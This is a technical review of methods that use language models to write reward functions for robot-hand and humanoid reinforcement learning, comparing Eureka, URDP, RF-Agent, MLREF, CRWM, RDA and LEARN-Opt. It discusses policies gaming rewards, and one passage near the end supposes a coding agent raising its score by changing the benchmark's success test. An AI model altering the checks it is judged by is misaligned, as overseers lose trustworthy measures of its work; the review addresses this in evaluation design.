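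Two rewards can correlate weakly even when they rank states in the same order. For example, a reward of exp(20 · opening) and a reward equal to the opening itself are both higher for whichever of two drawers is further open. But if the openings are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 metres, the correlation is only 0.75, because the first reward grows exponentially and the second linearly.

A negative correlation needs another explanation. The cabinet reward has a correlation of −0.30, although its components are conventional: bringing the gripper to the handle, closing the fingers around it and opening the drawer. The ShadowHand reward with a correlation of −0.26 and a score of 1.45 uses the rotation term exp(−0.5 · min(s, 1 − s)).

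| s | Rotation error | Rotation term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 120° | 0.78 |
| 0 | 180° | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 120° | 1.28 |
| −1 | 0° | 1.65 |

According to a comment in the code, the minimum keeps the distance between 0 and 1, but the distance actually runs from −1 to 0.5. By luck, the term still has its two peaks where s is 1 and −1, where the cube is exactly on target. From most orientations, a policy that follows this term turns the cube the right way. When s is between 0 and 0.5, however, the term favours turning the cube the long way around to the target. The term therefore rewards the obvious goal for this task, turning the cube to its target, but with an unintended distortion.

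The same reward has a similar mistake in its fingertip term, which is meant to favour fingertips close to the cube's centre. A fingertip's contribution falls from 0.61 at 5 centimetres to 0.37 just under 10 centimetres, but beyond 10 centimetres it jumps to its maximum of 1. The code multiplies the average contribution by the rotation term, then subtracts a penalty of 0.5 if any fingertip is beyond 10 centimetres. When the cube is on target with s at −1, the result is 1.00 with all five fingertips at 5 centimetres and 1.15 with all five beyond 10 centimetres.

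Errors like these could help by accident, for example by encouraging the hand to keep the cube moving. One could test this by correcting both terms, training policies on the original and corrected rewards with the same seeds, and comparing the task scores. If policies trained on the corrected reward scored lower, the errors would be worth studying further. No such test seems to exist, so it is premature to call the errors design principles.

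### Automatic warnings

Wang and colleagues tried to detect bad rewards from training statistics. None of their tasks involves hands. When they read rewards that a language model had written in one attempt, they found two common problems and a rarer one:

- **Reward flooding.** A small reward at every step outweighs the reward for finishing. One function for the grid game DoorKey gave 0.02 for each step forward. Fifty steps earned as much as the game's maximum reward for success. The policy walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.
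- **Misunderstood code.** The model confuses the numbers that stand for actions, for example, or uses a variable that doesn't exist.
- **Weak shaping.** The added terms are too small to guide learning.

A fuller description of the game's code fixed the detectable errors caused by misunderstanding that code. All the accepted rewards then passed an automatic check for invalid actions and undocumented variables. Such a check would not catch Eureka's quaternion error, because that code uses valid variables in a valid way and only the geometry is wrong.

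Wang and colleagues' system trains a policy briefly on each reward and can give the language model three warnings. It flags possible flooding if the average total reward per episode is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%, and possible weak shaping if the reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%. It reports a plateau if success stops improving for more than 1,000 episodes, but trial runs last only 500 episodes by default, too few to trigger this warning.

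The flooding warning gave false alarms. On KeyCorridor, another grid game, removing the warning raised the average success rate from 71% to 100%, though each version was run with only three seeds. The warning failed completely on running robots. Their tasks have no test for success, so the system recorded a success rate of zero alongside a reward of about 2,000 and warned of reward hacking in every round. This led the model to remove terms that had been helping.

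These thresholds would also fail on many hand tasks, because high reward without success can mean either that a policy is gaming the reward or that it is still learning the task. When Ma and colleagues trained a policy on the human reward for CatchUnderarm, a throw from one hand to the other, the success rate was still zero at the fourth checkpoint. The total reward per episode, estimated from the logged distances and rotation errors, was already at least about 1.8, enough to trigger the flooding warning. But the object was landing closer and closer to its target, and the success rate later reached 33%.

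### A bad reward or a learner that never gets there?

A success rate of zero does not show that the reward is at fault, because PPO may never have reached the states where a good reward would help. Eureka's rule of thumb, to rewrite the whole reward function if success is always near zero, does not account for this possibility.

Several tests can help to separate the two causes.

| Test | Suggests a bad reward | Suggests a problem with learning |
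|---|---|---|
| Compute the reward on recorded successes and failures | Failures score as high as successes | Successes score clearly higher |
| Train with a different reward and the same settings | The other reward works | Every reward fails |
| Start from a policy that can already do part of the task | It still fails | It now succeeds |
| Train for longer | Reward rises but success does not | Success rises too |
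| Train with more seeds | All of them fail | Some of them succeed |

Yang and colleagues ran the first test on recordings of a real robot that people had steered through 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each task. They paired every success with every failure and checked how often the success had the higher average reward. Rewards that a language model wrote without guidance ranked the pairs correctly 47.9% of the time for lifting a pot and 51.3% for opening scissors, about the same as chance. With CRWM's guidance, the figures were 95.3% and 94.5%. This test did not use PPO, so poor exploration cannot explain the failures.

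A reward function can pass the test and still be hard to learn from. A sparse reward passes perfectly because it rewards only successes, but PPO can rarely learn a two-handed task from it.

Wang and colleagues' results include clear cases of both causes. On DoorKey, a hand-written reward reached 100% success with the same learner that averaged 58% on single generated rewards, so the generated rewards caused the shortfall. On BlockedUnlockPickup, a longer game in which a ball blocks the door, no method exceeded 0.8%, including the hand-written reward, so rewriting the reward again would probably not have helped. The one-legged Hopper robot mainly needed more training. With 1,600 episodes in total, its standard reward led to an average return of 882, compared with 525 when some of those episodes were used to refine a generated reward.

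Among robot-hand tasks, pen spinning is the clearest case of a learning problem, because the same reward failed when the policy was trained from scratch and worked when the policy had first been trained on an easier task. BlockStack looks more like a reward problem, since PPO can learn the task from the human-written reward. On LiftUnderarm, one of Eureka's rewards apparently worked with some random seeds and failed with others, which points to a learning problem, although a better reward might make training more reliable.

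The cause of failure on DoorCloseOutward is unclear, because neither the human reward nor the generated ones work well. One test would be to start some training episodes with a hand already holding a door handle. If the same rewards then worked, the hard part would be grasping the handle, and a search for new rewards should concentrate on that step.

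## Do better search methods fix the failures?

Better search methods fix some of the failures, but not reliably. Each successor targets a particular weakness in Eureka's search, and several find better rewards than Eureka with the same number of training runs, at least in the papers that introduced them. The ranking changes when another group reruns the systems with a newer language model, and no search of about 80 candidates has reliably solved BlockStack or DoorCloseOutward.

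| System | Weakness in Eureka | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Revolve | Each round builds on a single reward | Keeps a population of rewards and combines them |
| R\* | The language model chooses terms and numbers together | Evolves the terms, then fits the numbers separately |
| URDP | Many drafts are near-duplicates, and the model chooses weights badly | Removes duplicates and leaves the weights to a numerical optimizer |
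| CARD | Every revision needs a training run | Checks the reward on recorded behaviour first |
| ORSO | Every candidate trains to the end | Divides training time among candidates as results arrive |
| RF-Agent | The prompt contains only the latest reward | Searches a tree of all earlier rewards |
| MLREF | Useful terms disappear between rounds | Keeps a pool of terms and undoes bad rounds |
| CRWM | Every task starts from nothing | Learns from other tasks which terms affect success |

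### Populations of rewards

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) keeps a population of reward functions, whereas Eureka bases new ones on a single parent. The language model either changes one reward function or combines parts of several (crossover). A term that disappears from one line of rewards can therefore survive in another. The original REvolve relies on human feedback about the resulting behaviour, so Gao and colleagues built an automatic version for their comparison.

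When both methods had 80 candidates, the automatic version did clearly better than Eureka on AllegroHand with GPT-4o-mini (18.40 targets in a row against 13.87) and clearly worse on ShadowHand with GPT-4o (9.02 against 12.27). The other two differences on these cube-turning tasks were within seed noise, so a population alone does not seem to be enough to improve on Eureka consistently.

R\*, by Li and colleagues, also keeps a population of reward functions and exchanges whole terms between them, but it sets their numerical parameters in a separate step. The language model writes five critics, which are functions that compare two short stretches of robot behaviour and pick the better one. R\* keeps the comparisons on which at least three critics agree, and adjusts the reward's parameters until the reward ranks those stretches the same way.

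If all five critics had to pick one of the two stretches, at least three would always agree, so the rule can filter anything out only if critics can also abstain or declare a tie. Critics written by the same model may also share its mistakes. Li and colleagues report that R\* learns faster and succeeds more often than Eureka on eight manipulation tasks from Isaac Gym and Bi-DexHands. Gao and colleagues, *MLREF*, and Yang and colleagues all omit R\* from their later comparisons.

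### Spending less training on bad candidates

CARD, by Sun and colleagues, tests a new reward on existing trajectories (recordings of robot behaviour) before using it to train a policy. If the reward ranks the trajectories in the wrong order, the language model revises it. This can catch rewards that favour failure over success without training a policy. The test helps less early in a search on a task like BlockStack, because there may be no successful trajectory to compare with the failures. The CARD experiments described earlier did not involve fingered hands.

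ORSO, by Zhang and colleagues, divides a shared training budget among candidate reward functions. At each step, it picks one candidate, trains its policy a little further, measures the task score and updates its estimate of how good the candidate is. It also tracks how often it has picked each candidate, so it can return to those it has barely tried.

With the same budget, ORSO, which gives more training to candidates that do well early, outperformed training every candidate to the end by 56%. This approach could drop a reward that starts slowly, such as the human-written one for CatchUnderarm, which produced no successes in the first four of ten checkpoints. No way of dividing the budget can help if none of the candidates works.

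### Leaving the weights to an optimizer

URDP starts with 16 drafts per round and compares their terms by both the text and the meaning of the code. If 12 of the 16 drafts contain nearly the same term, that term gets an uncertainty of 1 − 12/16, or 0.25. When whole drafts are nearly identical, URDP trains only one of them.

It then tunes the weights of the remaining rewards with Bayesian optimization. This method fits a statistical model to the scores measured so far, uses it to predict which weights might score higher, tries them and updates the model. URDP also multiplies the expected gain from new weights by

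exp(−Σ Uⱼ · (θⱼ − θⱼ\*)²),

where θⱼ is the new weight of term j, θⱼ\* is its best weight so far and Uⱼ is its uncertainty. Moving a weight by 1 cuts the expected gain to 37% if the term's uncertainty is 1, but only to 90% if it is 0.1. URDP therefore stays closer to known good weights for unusual terms.

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* also describes giving unusual rewards more rounds of tuning, but its printed pseudocode gives them fewer, because it divides the number of rounds by the uncertainty.

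The case for separating terms from weights rests partly on Eureka's regressions. The paper reports that Eureka's performance regressed on 23% of Isaac tasks, compared with 1% for URDP, and that in 75% of these cases the language model had changed only the numbers. Neither 23% nor 1% is a possible share of nine Isaac tasks, so the figures probably count something else, such as rounds. Some of the regressions may also be noise. In a ShadowHand example, Eureka's normalized score went from 1.045 to 0.898, 1.019 and 0.955 over four rounds. On the scale used by Gao and colleagues, that range equals about 1.3 consecutive targets, and two training runs with the same reward can easily differ by that much.

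URDP's overall result is stronger, at 0.675 against Eureka's 0.466 on the 20 two-handed tasks with the same number of training runs. URDP reached its best reward after 57.8 runs on average, compared with 80.05 for Eureka. When the researchers let the language model choose the weights again, performance fell on the tasks they tested. This supports the earlier suspicion that much of the work in later rounds is numerical tuning, which an ordinary optimizer can do better.

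### How RF-Agent searches a tree

Gao and colleagues store every reward as a node in a tree, together with the plan behind it, its task score and its training statistics. A revision becomes a child of the reward it came from. To choose what to revise next, RF-Agent starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

(Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) + λ · [√(2 · ln(N_parent + 1) / N) + softmax(v)].

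Q is the child's value, based on its own task score and those of its descendants. N is how often the search has visited the child, and v is the language model's rating of the reward. The first part favours rewards that have done well, and the square root favours those the search has visited less often. The factor λ starts at 0.4 and falls steadily to zero, so the search explores less as it goes on.

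Suppose a parent has two children, one visited 32 times and the other eight times. Ratings aside, RF-Agent starts out choosing the less visited child if its normalized value is within 0.19 of the other's. Halfway through the search, the gap must be under 0.10.

After training new rewards, RF-Agent updates each ancestor's value to 0.3 times its old value plus 0.7 times that of its best child. A reward that scored 0.2 but has a revision that scored 0.8 rises to 0.62, so a poor reward with a promising descendant remains a candidate for further revision. A lucky training run raises the value of a whole branch in the same way.

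RF-Agent makes eight new rewards at a time, using five kinds of edit:

- **Structural change** (two rewards): add, remove or rewrite terms in the parent.
- **Parameter change** (two): keep the terms and adjust the numbers.
- **Crossover** (two): combine the parent with high-scoring rewards from anywhere in the tree.
- **Path reasoning** (one): look at the sequence of revisions that led to the parent and continue what helped.
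- **Different idea** (one): write a reward with a different structure from the parent and some randomly chosen rewards.

The rating v is meant for hard tasks, where early candidates often all score near zero and Q does not distinguish them. The language model rates how well the reward matches an imagined expert performance of the task, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the softmax covers eight siblings, the best rating adds at most about 0.18 more than the worst, so the rating can break ties but rarely override a large difference in scores.

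The reward that Gao and colleagues print for the passing task CatchAbreast shows what such ratings might miss. A balance term penalizes the difference between the object's distances from the two hands. If the hands are 40 centimetres apart, holding the object in either hand lowers the reward by up to 0.4 per step, although the task begins and ends with the object in one hand. Another term is described as encouraging smooth movement but measures the distance between the hands. The balance term remains in the structural, parameter and crossover edits they print. It may help by drawing the hands together, but the code does not match its description any better than Eureka's did.

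### Which parts of RF-Agent matter?

RF-Agent also has the model write a plan before coding each reward, then revise the plan after the code runs to match what the code does. Gao and colleagues removed these steps and some of the edits in tests with GPT-4o-mini on AllegroHand.

| Version | Targets in a row |
|---|---|
| Full RF-Agent | 22.52 |
| Without the "different idea" edit | 22.19 |
| Structural and parameter changes only | 18.76 |
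| Crossover and path reasoning only | 19.21 |
| Without the plan before the code | 18.07 |
| Without correcting the plan afterwards | 18.55 |
| Without either planning step | 14.64 |
| Eureka with the same model | 13.87 |

Without the planning steps, RF-Agent still has its search tree but barely outperforms Eureka, so most of its lead on this task depends on the plans. This makes some sense, because later edits use the old plans as a record of what each reward does, and errors in that record could lead to worse edits. Adding plans to Eureka would show whether they also help without a tree.

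The choice of edits matters less. Using only local or only global changes did worse than mixing them, but the "different idea" edit made no measurable difference. Replacing the selection formula with simpler rules, such as always revising the best reward, caused a large drop in performance on at least one of three tasks, none of which was two-handed.

Language models may have memorized rewards for standard tasks, so Gao and colleagues made up two new tasks for a four-legged robot. In the first, lying on its back, the robot had a success rate of 0.73 with RF-Agent's rewards and 0.64 with Eureka's. In the second, running to a checkpoint and returning, the rates were 0.82 and 0.52. These tasks don't involve hands, but the results suggest that RF-Agent's advantage is not just better recall of published code.

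RF-Agent used more text than Eureka, so a search on the Ant task cost $0.32, compared with $0.18 for Eureka. Most of the computation went to training. A search on four RTX 3090 graphics cards took about nine hours for an Isaac task and 40 hours for a two-handed task.

### How MLREF builds rewards from a pool

*MLREF* treats a reward as a weighted sum of separate functions, called modules:

R(s, a) = w₁ · m₁(s, a) + … + w_K · m_K(s, a), with K at most 5.

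The language model first describes four to six modules, then writes the code for each. One module might measure the distance to a handle and another the height of a pot. In later rounds, the model can add, delete or replace a module, or change its code. Modules stay in the pool even when the current reward does not use them.

Two credit scores determine the weights. For the first, the language model chooses modules and proposes weights, which MLREF rescales to add up to 1. The second measures how closely a module's reward tracked the task score during the previous training run. MLREF calculates the correlation between the two curves, allowing for a delay, and averages it with the correlation between their changes over 30 steps. It smooths both credits over rounds, converts each into shares that add up to 1, and averages the shares:

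sᵢ = 0.5 · (language-model share) + 0.5 · (correlation share).

To choose modules, MLREF adds a bonus for those it has rarely used:

sᵢ + 0.2 · √ln(U + 1) / (nᵢ + 1),

where nᵢ is how often it has used module i and U is the total over all modules. The five modules with the highest results enter the reward, with sᵢ as their weights. The bonus affects only the choice, so a neglected module can enter with a weight too small to make much difference.

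A reward term's correlation with the task score is an imperfect guide to its usefulness. Eureka's first ShadowHand reward had only one term, which stayed almost flat while the task score grew tenfold. On BlockStack, the score often stays near zero throughout training, so there is little variation for any term to correlate with.

Correlation also ignores scale. Suppose one of five modules produces values 100 times as large as the others, and the language model gives it a weight of 0.01 to compensate. Before any training, all five have a correlation share of 0.2, so this module's weight becomes 0.5 · 0.01 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.105. This is about ten times the weight the language model assigned, and the module could dominate the reward. The language model can rewrite the module in the next round, but the formula itself does not correct for the difference in scale.

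### Merging and undoing

In each round, MLREF trains policies with three versions of the pool. It discards versions that score more than 0.1 below the best result so far, then merges the modules from the rest. If two modules have the same name, it keeps the one from the higher-scoring version. If no version passes, MLREF returns to the previous pool and gives the language model a description of what failed.

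This rule directly addresses the loss of useful terms. It still depends on single training runs, so one lucky score can make later, equally good versions fail. On a task with a low success rate, the margin may also allow almost any version to pass. If the margin is an absolute difference and the best score so far is 0.10, a version that never succeeds still passes.

*MLREF* presents its method's steadier progress as an advantage over Eureka, whose scores rose and fell sharply between rounds on ShadowHand and CatchAbreast. But Eureka saves its best reward, so a bad round only wastes training time. Averaged over all 17 tasks, MLREF started lower than Eureka but kept improving after Eureka levelled off.

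The ablations give only limited support for the pool. The published averages cover Ant, BottleCap and BlockStack, but the last column below leaves out BlockStack.

| Version | Share of full performance, three tasks | Without BlockStack |
|---|---|---|
| Without the pool | 73.2% | 96% |
| Without credit-based weights | 63.9% | 89% |
| Without reflection | 53.3% | 71% |
| GPT-4o instead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.9% | 45% |

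Without the pool, MLREF did about as well on BottleCap and only slightly worse on Ant, so the evidence for the pool comes mainly from BlockStack. The gap there is about two standard errors, counting only seed noise, and repeating the search could change it. Reflection and the choice of language model have clearer effects.

### Learning from other tasks

CRWM, by Yang and colleagues, tries to learn which reward terms affect success before it sees a new task. It works as follows:

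1. Yang and colleagues collected reward terms that Eureka and URDP had written for 14 of the 20 two-handed tasks. They gave equivalent terms a common name, so that the position of a pot and the position of a bottle both became "object position".
2. They took 140 reward functions and trained a policy with each one under 30 different sets of weights. This produced 4,200 policies, along with their success rates and step-by-step records of the variables behind each term.
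3. A pretrained model called LimiX used the success rates to draft a graph of which terms affect which others, and which affect success.
4. A second step corrected the draft with the step-by-step records. It looked for a fixed graph that could predict each step from the one before, while letting the strength of each link vary with the situation. A link between touching and moving an object, for example, matters only during contact.
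5. For a new task, the language model receives the strong links as text. Its instructions are to exclude any term with no path to success, then write 16 rewards.

Yang and colleagues call this zero-shot because the language model never revises the rewards after seeing results, but they still train policies with the 16 candidate rewards. They do not state whether the reported success rate is the best candidate's or an average.

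CRWM averaged 0.85 on the six tasks held out from the preparation. Yang and colleagues report that it beat Eureka and matched URDP on LiftUnderarm and CatchOver2Underarm. Eureka needed four rounds of revision to reach its best results on the six tasks, and URDP needed one to four. All the systems used DeepSeek-V3.2.

The new tasks were somewhat familiar. CatchAbreast and CatchOver2Underarm were held out, but the 14 tasks used for preparation must have included at least one of the benchmark's three other throwing tasks. The good results on Kettle and LiftUnderarm are more impressive, because the same language model almost never succeeded on them without guidance.

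An accurate graph seems essential. The average fell to 0.36 without the draft from LimiX, to 0.35 when the links could not vary with the situation, and to 0.38 when the second step could not overrule the draft. When the language model guessed the graph from the task description, the average was only 0.09. One reason could be that the model is told to exclude terms that have no path to success in the graph. If the graph lacks the link from gripping to success, for example, the model has to leave out a term that the hands need.

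The preparation also means that CRWM takes more training runs than Eureka when there are only a few new tasks. Including the 4,200 preparatory runs, the six new tasks took an average of about 716 runs each, compared with 80 for one Eureka search. After the preparation, CRWM uses 64 fewer runs per task than one Eureka search, so it would need 66 new tasks to make up for the preparatory runs. Compared with Eureka's original procedure of five searches per task, it would need 11. These figures exclude the earlier searches that supplied the reward terms.

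CRWM could still be worthwhile for a laboratory that trains the same pair of hands on many tasks or needs a new skill quickly. However, Yang and colleagues note that it cannot account for quantities missing from its list of terms, such as the flow of a liquid.

### Do the gains hold at equal budget?

The table summarizes the comparisons whose main conditions are known. "Training runs" means the number of candidate rewards a search can test on each task.

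| System | Training runs | Language model | Independent searches | Result against Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolve, automatic version | 80 on Isaac tasks | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | Not stated | Mixed on the cube-turning tasks |
| URDP | Same as Eureka | DeepSeek-V3 | Not stated | 0.675 against 0.466 on 20 two-handed tasks |
| RF-Agent, original paper | 80 on Isaac tasks, 512 on two-handed tasks | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | Not stated | Ahead on both cube-turning tasks and most two-handed tasks |
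| RF-Agent, rerun in *MLREF* | 80 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | One | 0.651 against 0.664 on ten two-handed tasks |
| MLREF | 81 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best of three | 0.708 against 0.664 on the same ten tasks |
| CRWM | 16, after 4,200 on other tasks | DeepSeek-V3.2 | One batch | Ahead on at least two of six new tasks, at an unequal budget |

URDP, RF-Agent and MLREF each have the highest average in the paper that introduced them. Of the three, only RF-Agent has been rerun by a separate group, and in that rerun its lead over Eureka on two-handed tasks disappeared. URDP also did well in the CRWM paper, but that paper shares authors with the URDP paper.

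The rerun does not show that Eureka is better than RF-Agent. The difference of 0.013 is about 0.3 standard errors, even counting only seed noise. Eureka did much better on GraspAndPlace and RF-Agent did much better on Kettle, and these two differences nearly cancel out.

RF-Agent may need more candidates to benefit from its tree search. At eight new rewards per round, 512 candidates allow up to 64 rounds of selection, while 80 allow ten. But the small number of candidates can't be the whole explanation, because in the original paper RF-Agent also beat Eureka on the cube-turning tasks when it had 80 candidates.

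MLREF's overall lead, too, comes from only a few tasks. It has the highest success rate on just two of the ten two-handed tasks, BlockStack and LiftUnderarm. On the other eight, the average success rate is 0.744 for Eureka, 0.733 for RF-Agent and 0.730 for MLREF. The overall lead is also no larger than the variation between random seeds.

URDP has the largest advantage at equal budget and covers all 20 two-handed tasks, so it is the most promising of these results and the one that most needs to be rerun by another group with a newer language model.

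### Would a stronger language model do as well?

Comparisons on the cube-turning tasks suggest that a stronger language model can provide much of the improvement gained from a better search method. The table shows the average number of consecutive targets reached.

| Language model | AllegroHand: Eureka | AllegroHand: RF-Agent | ShadowHand: Eureka | ShadowHand: RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.87 | 22.52 | 10.81 | 13.13 |
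| GPT-4o | 22.55 | 24.04 | 12.27 | 14.09 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, longer training | 25.48 | 27.41 | 17.11 | 16.53 |

On AllegroHand, Eureka with GPT-4o did as well as RF-Agent with GPT-4o-mini. RF-Agent led Eureka on that task by 62% with the weakest model and by 7% to 8% with the other two. On ShadowHand, its lead fell from 21% to 15%, and then it trailed slightly. Longer training may have narrowed the gap in the last row by bringing both systems closer to the best possible score.

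This comparison still uses Eureka's rounds of revision. A simpler method would be to ask a strong model for many first drafts of the reward function, train a policy with each one and keep the best. The evidence on this method is mostly negative. In Eureka's original experiments, two rounds of 16 drafts beat 32 first drafts, and 16 drafts from DeepSeek-V3.2 almost never worked on Kettle or LiftUnderarm.

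However, failure with 16 drafts is only weak evidence that 80 would also fail. If 3% of drafts worked, a batch of 16 would have a 39% chance of containing at least one working reward, and a batch of 80 would have a 91% chance. A stronger model would presumably also write working drafts more often. On CatchAbreast, Eureka with DeepSeek-V4-Flash got its best result in the first round, so further revision did not help.

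No one seems to have published a comparison of 80 first drafts with Eureka, URDP, RF-Agent and MLREF on the two-handed tasks that uses the same current model for all of them. Without one, nobody can tell how much the search methods still add to what the model can do by itself.

Another gap is the lack of tests of coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run programs and decide what to do next. *RDA* describes an agent that designs rewards but tests it on other benchmarks. On the two-handed tasks, an agent could check that an aligned cube earns more reward than a misaligned one, stop a hopeless training run early, or call a numerical optimizer to set the reward weights. It could thus combine much of what CARD, ORSO and URDP do, choosing its own steps instead of following a fixed procedure. A fair evaluation would give the agent 80 training runs per task and deny it access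 to the benchmark's success test, so that it could not raise its score by changing the test.

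## What happens when there is no trusted score to search against?

Eureka depends on the task score F at every stage of its search, including choosing which candidate to revise and picking the best of the five searches. Reward totals cannot replace F, because a policy can collect plenty of reward and still fail the task, as the one that held the scissors slightly open did.

If the score F omits part of a task, Eureka does not select for that part. The Kettle test, for example, ignores whether the kettle tilts. Suppose four of 16 candidate rewards teach the hands to pour, the other 12 teach them only to hold the spout by the bucket, and all 16 pass the test equally often. Eureka would then select a reward that teaches pouring a quarter of the time. It would do so less often if pouring made the hands miss the right position slightly more often.

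Ma and colleagues list this dependence among Eureka's limitations, and give "running in a stable gait" as an example of behaviour that is hard to express as a formula. Starting from a human reward does not remove the problem, because their experiments with human rewards still used F to choose among the revisions. Researchers have tried replacing F with comments from a person, with a model that evaluates images of the robot, and with measures that a language model writes.

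### A person describes what went wrong

Ma and colleagues tested human feedback on a simulated humanoid, whose task score is its forward speed. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round instead of 16, and a person's everyday-language comments on the robot's gait replaced the training statistics as feedback. The complaints about duck walking and hopping described earlier come from this experiment.

Afterwards, 20 students from outside the project watched two videos in random order, one of the gait trained with human feedback and one of the gait from Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the gait trained with human feedback, although it was somewhat slower. Ma and colleagues also describe it as safer and more stable.

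So a higher F did not give these viewers the gait they wanted. The study is weaker evidence that human feedback works reliably, because it compares two videos, each from one policy, and cannot show how often a second round of conversations would produce a gait that people like. The vote is also imprecise, since with 20 raters even a 15 to 5 split would be compatible with 51% to 91% support among similar viewers.

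Writing one reward per round also leaves no alternatives to choose from, so if GPT-4 writes a bad reward, the next revision starts from it. Keeping Eureka's usual 80 candidates would require someone to watch up to 80 policies per search.

Ma and colleagues wanted feedback that required no expertise, and anyone can recognize a duck walk. But a person would struggle to notice from a video that the torso penalty had been dropped, unless they also compared the two reward functions or their descriptions.

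### A model looks at the robot

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, give the job of watching the robot to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Their system, RDA, works as follows:

1. GPT-5 splits the instruction into about five to ten subtasks.
2. It writes several rewards with terms based on the subtasks, and RDA trains a policy on each reward.
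3. For three recorded attempts by each policy, GPT-5 receives 20 images and the values of the reward terms. It scores every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and gives its reasons.
4. RDA selects the reward whose policy has the highest average score.
5. GPT-5 rewords a subtask if necessary and revises the reward to address the failures it found.

RDA repeats this for five rounds. It still uses a coded success test to write rewards, though not to select them. GPT-5 can read the benchmark's test in the code and is instructed to include a large one-time reward for when the robot passes it. The experiments therefore show what a model judge adds to a coded test, but not how well RDA would work without one.

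In one task, a humanoid has to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. An early policy leaned on the package with its torso. GPT-5 gave the subtask of placing both hands on the package a score of 0.5, then reworded it to require continuous contact with both hands. It also multiplied the reward for moving the package forward by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so that pushing with the torso alone would earn very little.

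Averaging the subtask scores gives the final goal little weight. The seven scores for this policy average 0.64, although the package never came within the required 10 centimetres of its goal. In another example from the paper, a robot arm holds a charger in front of a socket without inserting it and still averages 0.70 over five subtasks. RDA can therefore rank a policy that follows most of the instruction but misses the final goal above one that reaches the goal in the wrong way.

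### Success without following the instruction

Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill, a robot-arm benchmark, and four whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench. They gave Eureka the same language model, instructions and compute budget. Both systems trained policies with the learning algorithm SAC rather than PPO, using three seeds per task.

The success rates come from the benchmarks' own tests. Lee and colleagues also report an "alignment rate", for which GPT-4.1 rated videos of each policy by how well the behaviour followed the instruction. Both rates range from 0 to 1. The table gives averages for each benchmark and results for four individual tasks.

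| Tasks | Success: RDA | Success: Eureka | Success: human reward | Alignment: RDA | Alignment: Eureka | Alignment: human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill, average of 12 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| HumanoidBench, average of 4 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Lift a peg upright | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Plug in a charger | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
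| Push a package | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Shoot a basketball | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

On the package task, Eureka's policies succeeded 95% of the time but had an alignment rate of only 0.29. Lee and colleagues show one policy throwing the package to the goal instead of pushing it, which counts as a success because the test checks only where the package ends up.

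RDA's policies also reached full success on this task in an early round, when their alignment rate was still 0.30. Later rounds raised that rate to 0.68, whereas a search guided only by success would have had nothing left to improve.

The comparison of alignment rates favours RDA, because one model's assessment of the behaviour guided RDA's search and another model's assessment was the final measure. Eureka, by contrast, was prompted to maximize task success. On HumanoidBench, each system did better on the measure closer to its own target.

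In the preprint, Lee and colleagues write that RDA and Eureka "substantially outperform" human-designed rewards on ManiSkill. The journal version repeats this sentence and the same numbers, but its cover page describes RDA's success rates on the two benchmarks as "competitive with" those of human rewards and earlier automated methods. RDA's success rate on ManiSkill is 0.90, against 0.74 for the human rewards and 0.87 for Eureka. "Substantially outperform" fits the comparison with the human rewards, although three of the 12 tasks account for nearly all of that gap, and "competitive with" fits the comparison with Eureka. The cover page also states that Eureka succeeds more often on some tasks. When stacking cubes, for example, the success rate is 1.00 for Eureka, 0.99 for the human reward and 0.67 for RDA.

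### Who checks the judge?

Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-5 for the final ratings to reduce the risk that a model would favour its own work. They report no comparison with human ratings, so the accuracy of GPT-4.1's ratings is unknown.

The basketball result suggests that GPT-4.1's ratings can be badly wrong. RDA's policies never scored a basket, and Lee and colleagues report that rewarding the robot for catching the ball kept it from exploring throws. The policies still received a perfect alignment rate, even though the rating instructions reserve the top two of five grades for attempts that achieve the goal. Either GPT-4.1 made a serious mistake or the published figure is wrong.

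The basketball task strongly affects RDA's lead in alignment on HumanoidBench. Without it, RDA averages 0.60 and Eureka averages 0.46. If RDA's policies had received the lowest grade for basketball and nothing else had changed, RDA would average 0.45, slightly below Eureka's 0.47.

The ratings may also be less precise than the paper suggests. Lee and colleagues describe 60 ratings per task, from three seeds, five videos per seed and four ratings per video. But every alignment rate in the paper's task-by-task appendix is, after rounding, a multiple of 1/24. Six ratings on a five-point scale would produce steps of that size, while 60 would usually produce values in between. The paper also describes dividing the ratings by five, which cannot give a result below 0.2. Many of the printed rates are lower, so the calculation must have differed from the description.

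One person could rate the videos for each method in four hours, spending a minute on each. Sixteen tasks, with three seeds per task and five videos per seed, come to 240 videos.

### Measures that the model writes for itself

LEARN-Opt, by Cardenoso and Caarls, has a language model write the code that scores each policy. People supply a description of the robot and the objective in plain language. The model then builds a small program, called an analyser, in four steps:

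1. It describes what good behaviour would look like.
2. It proposes a numerical measure of that behaviour.
3. It writes code that calculates the measure from recorded states and actions, and tests the code on sample data.
4. It writes a second function that ranks the candidates by the measure.

LEARN-Opt repeats this process to build three analysers, each with its own measure. Each analyser picks one candidate, and LEARN-Opt selects the majority choice. The analysers stay the same for the rest of the search, so a bad measure from the first round stays in use until the last.

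Voting among the three analysers helps if they make different mistakes. If each picks the best candidate 60% of the time, independently of the others, at least two of the three will pick it 65% of the time. The gain shrinks if they make the same mistakes, which is likely when one language model writes all three from the same description.

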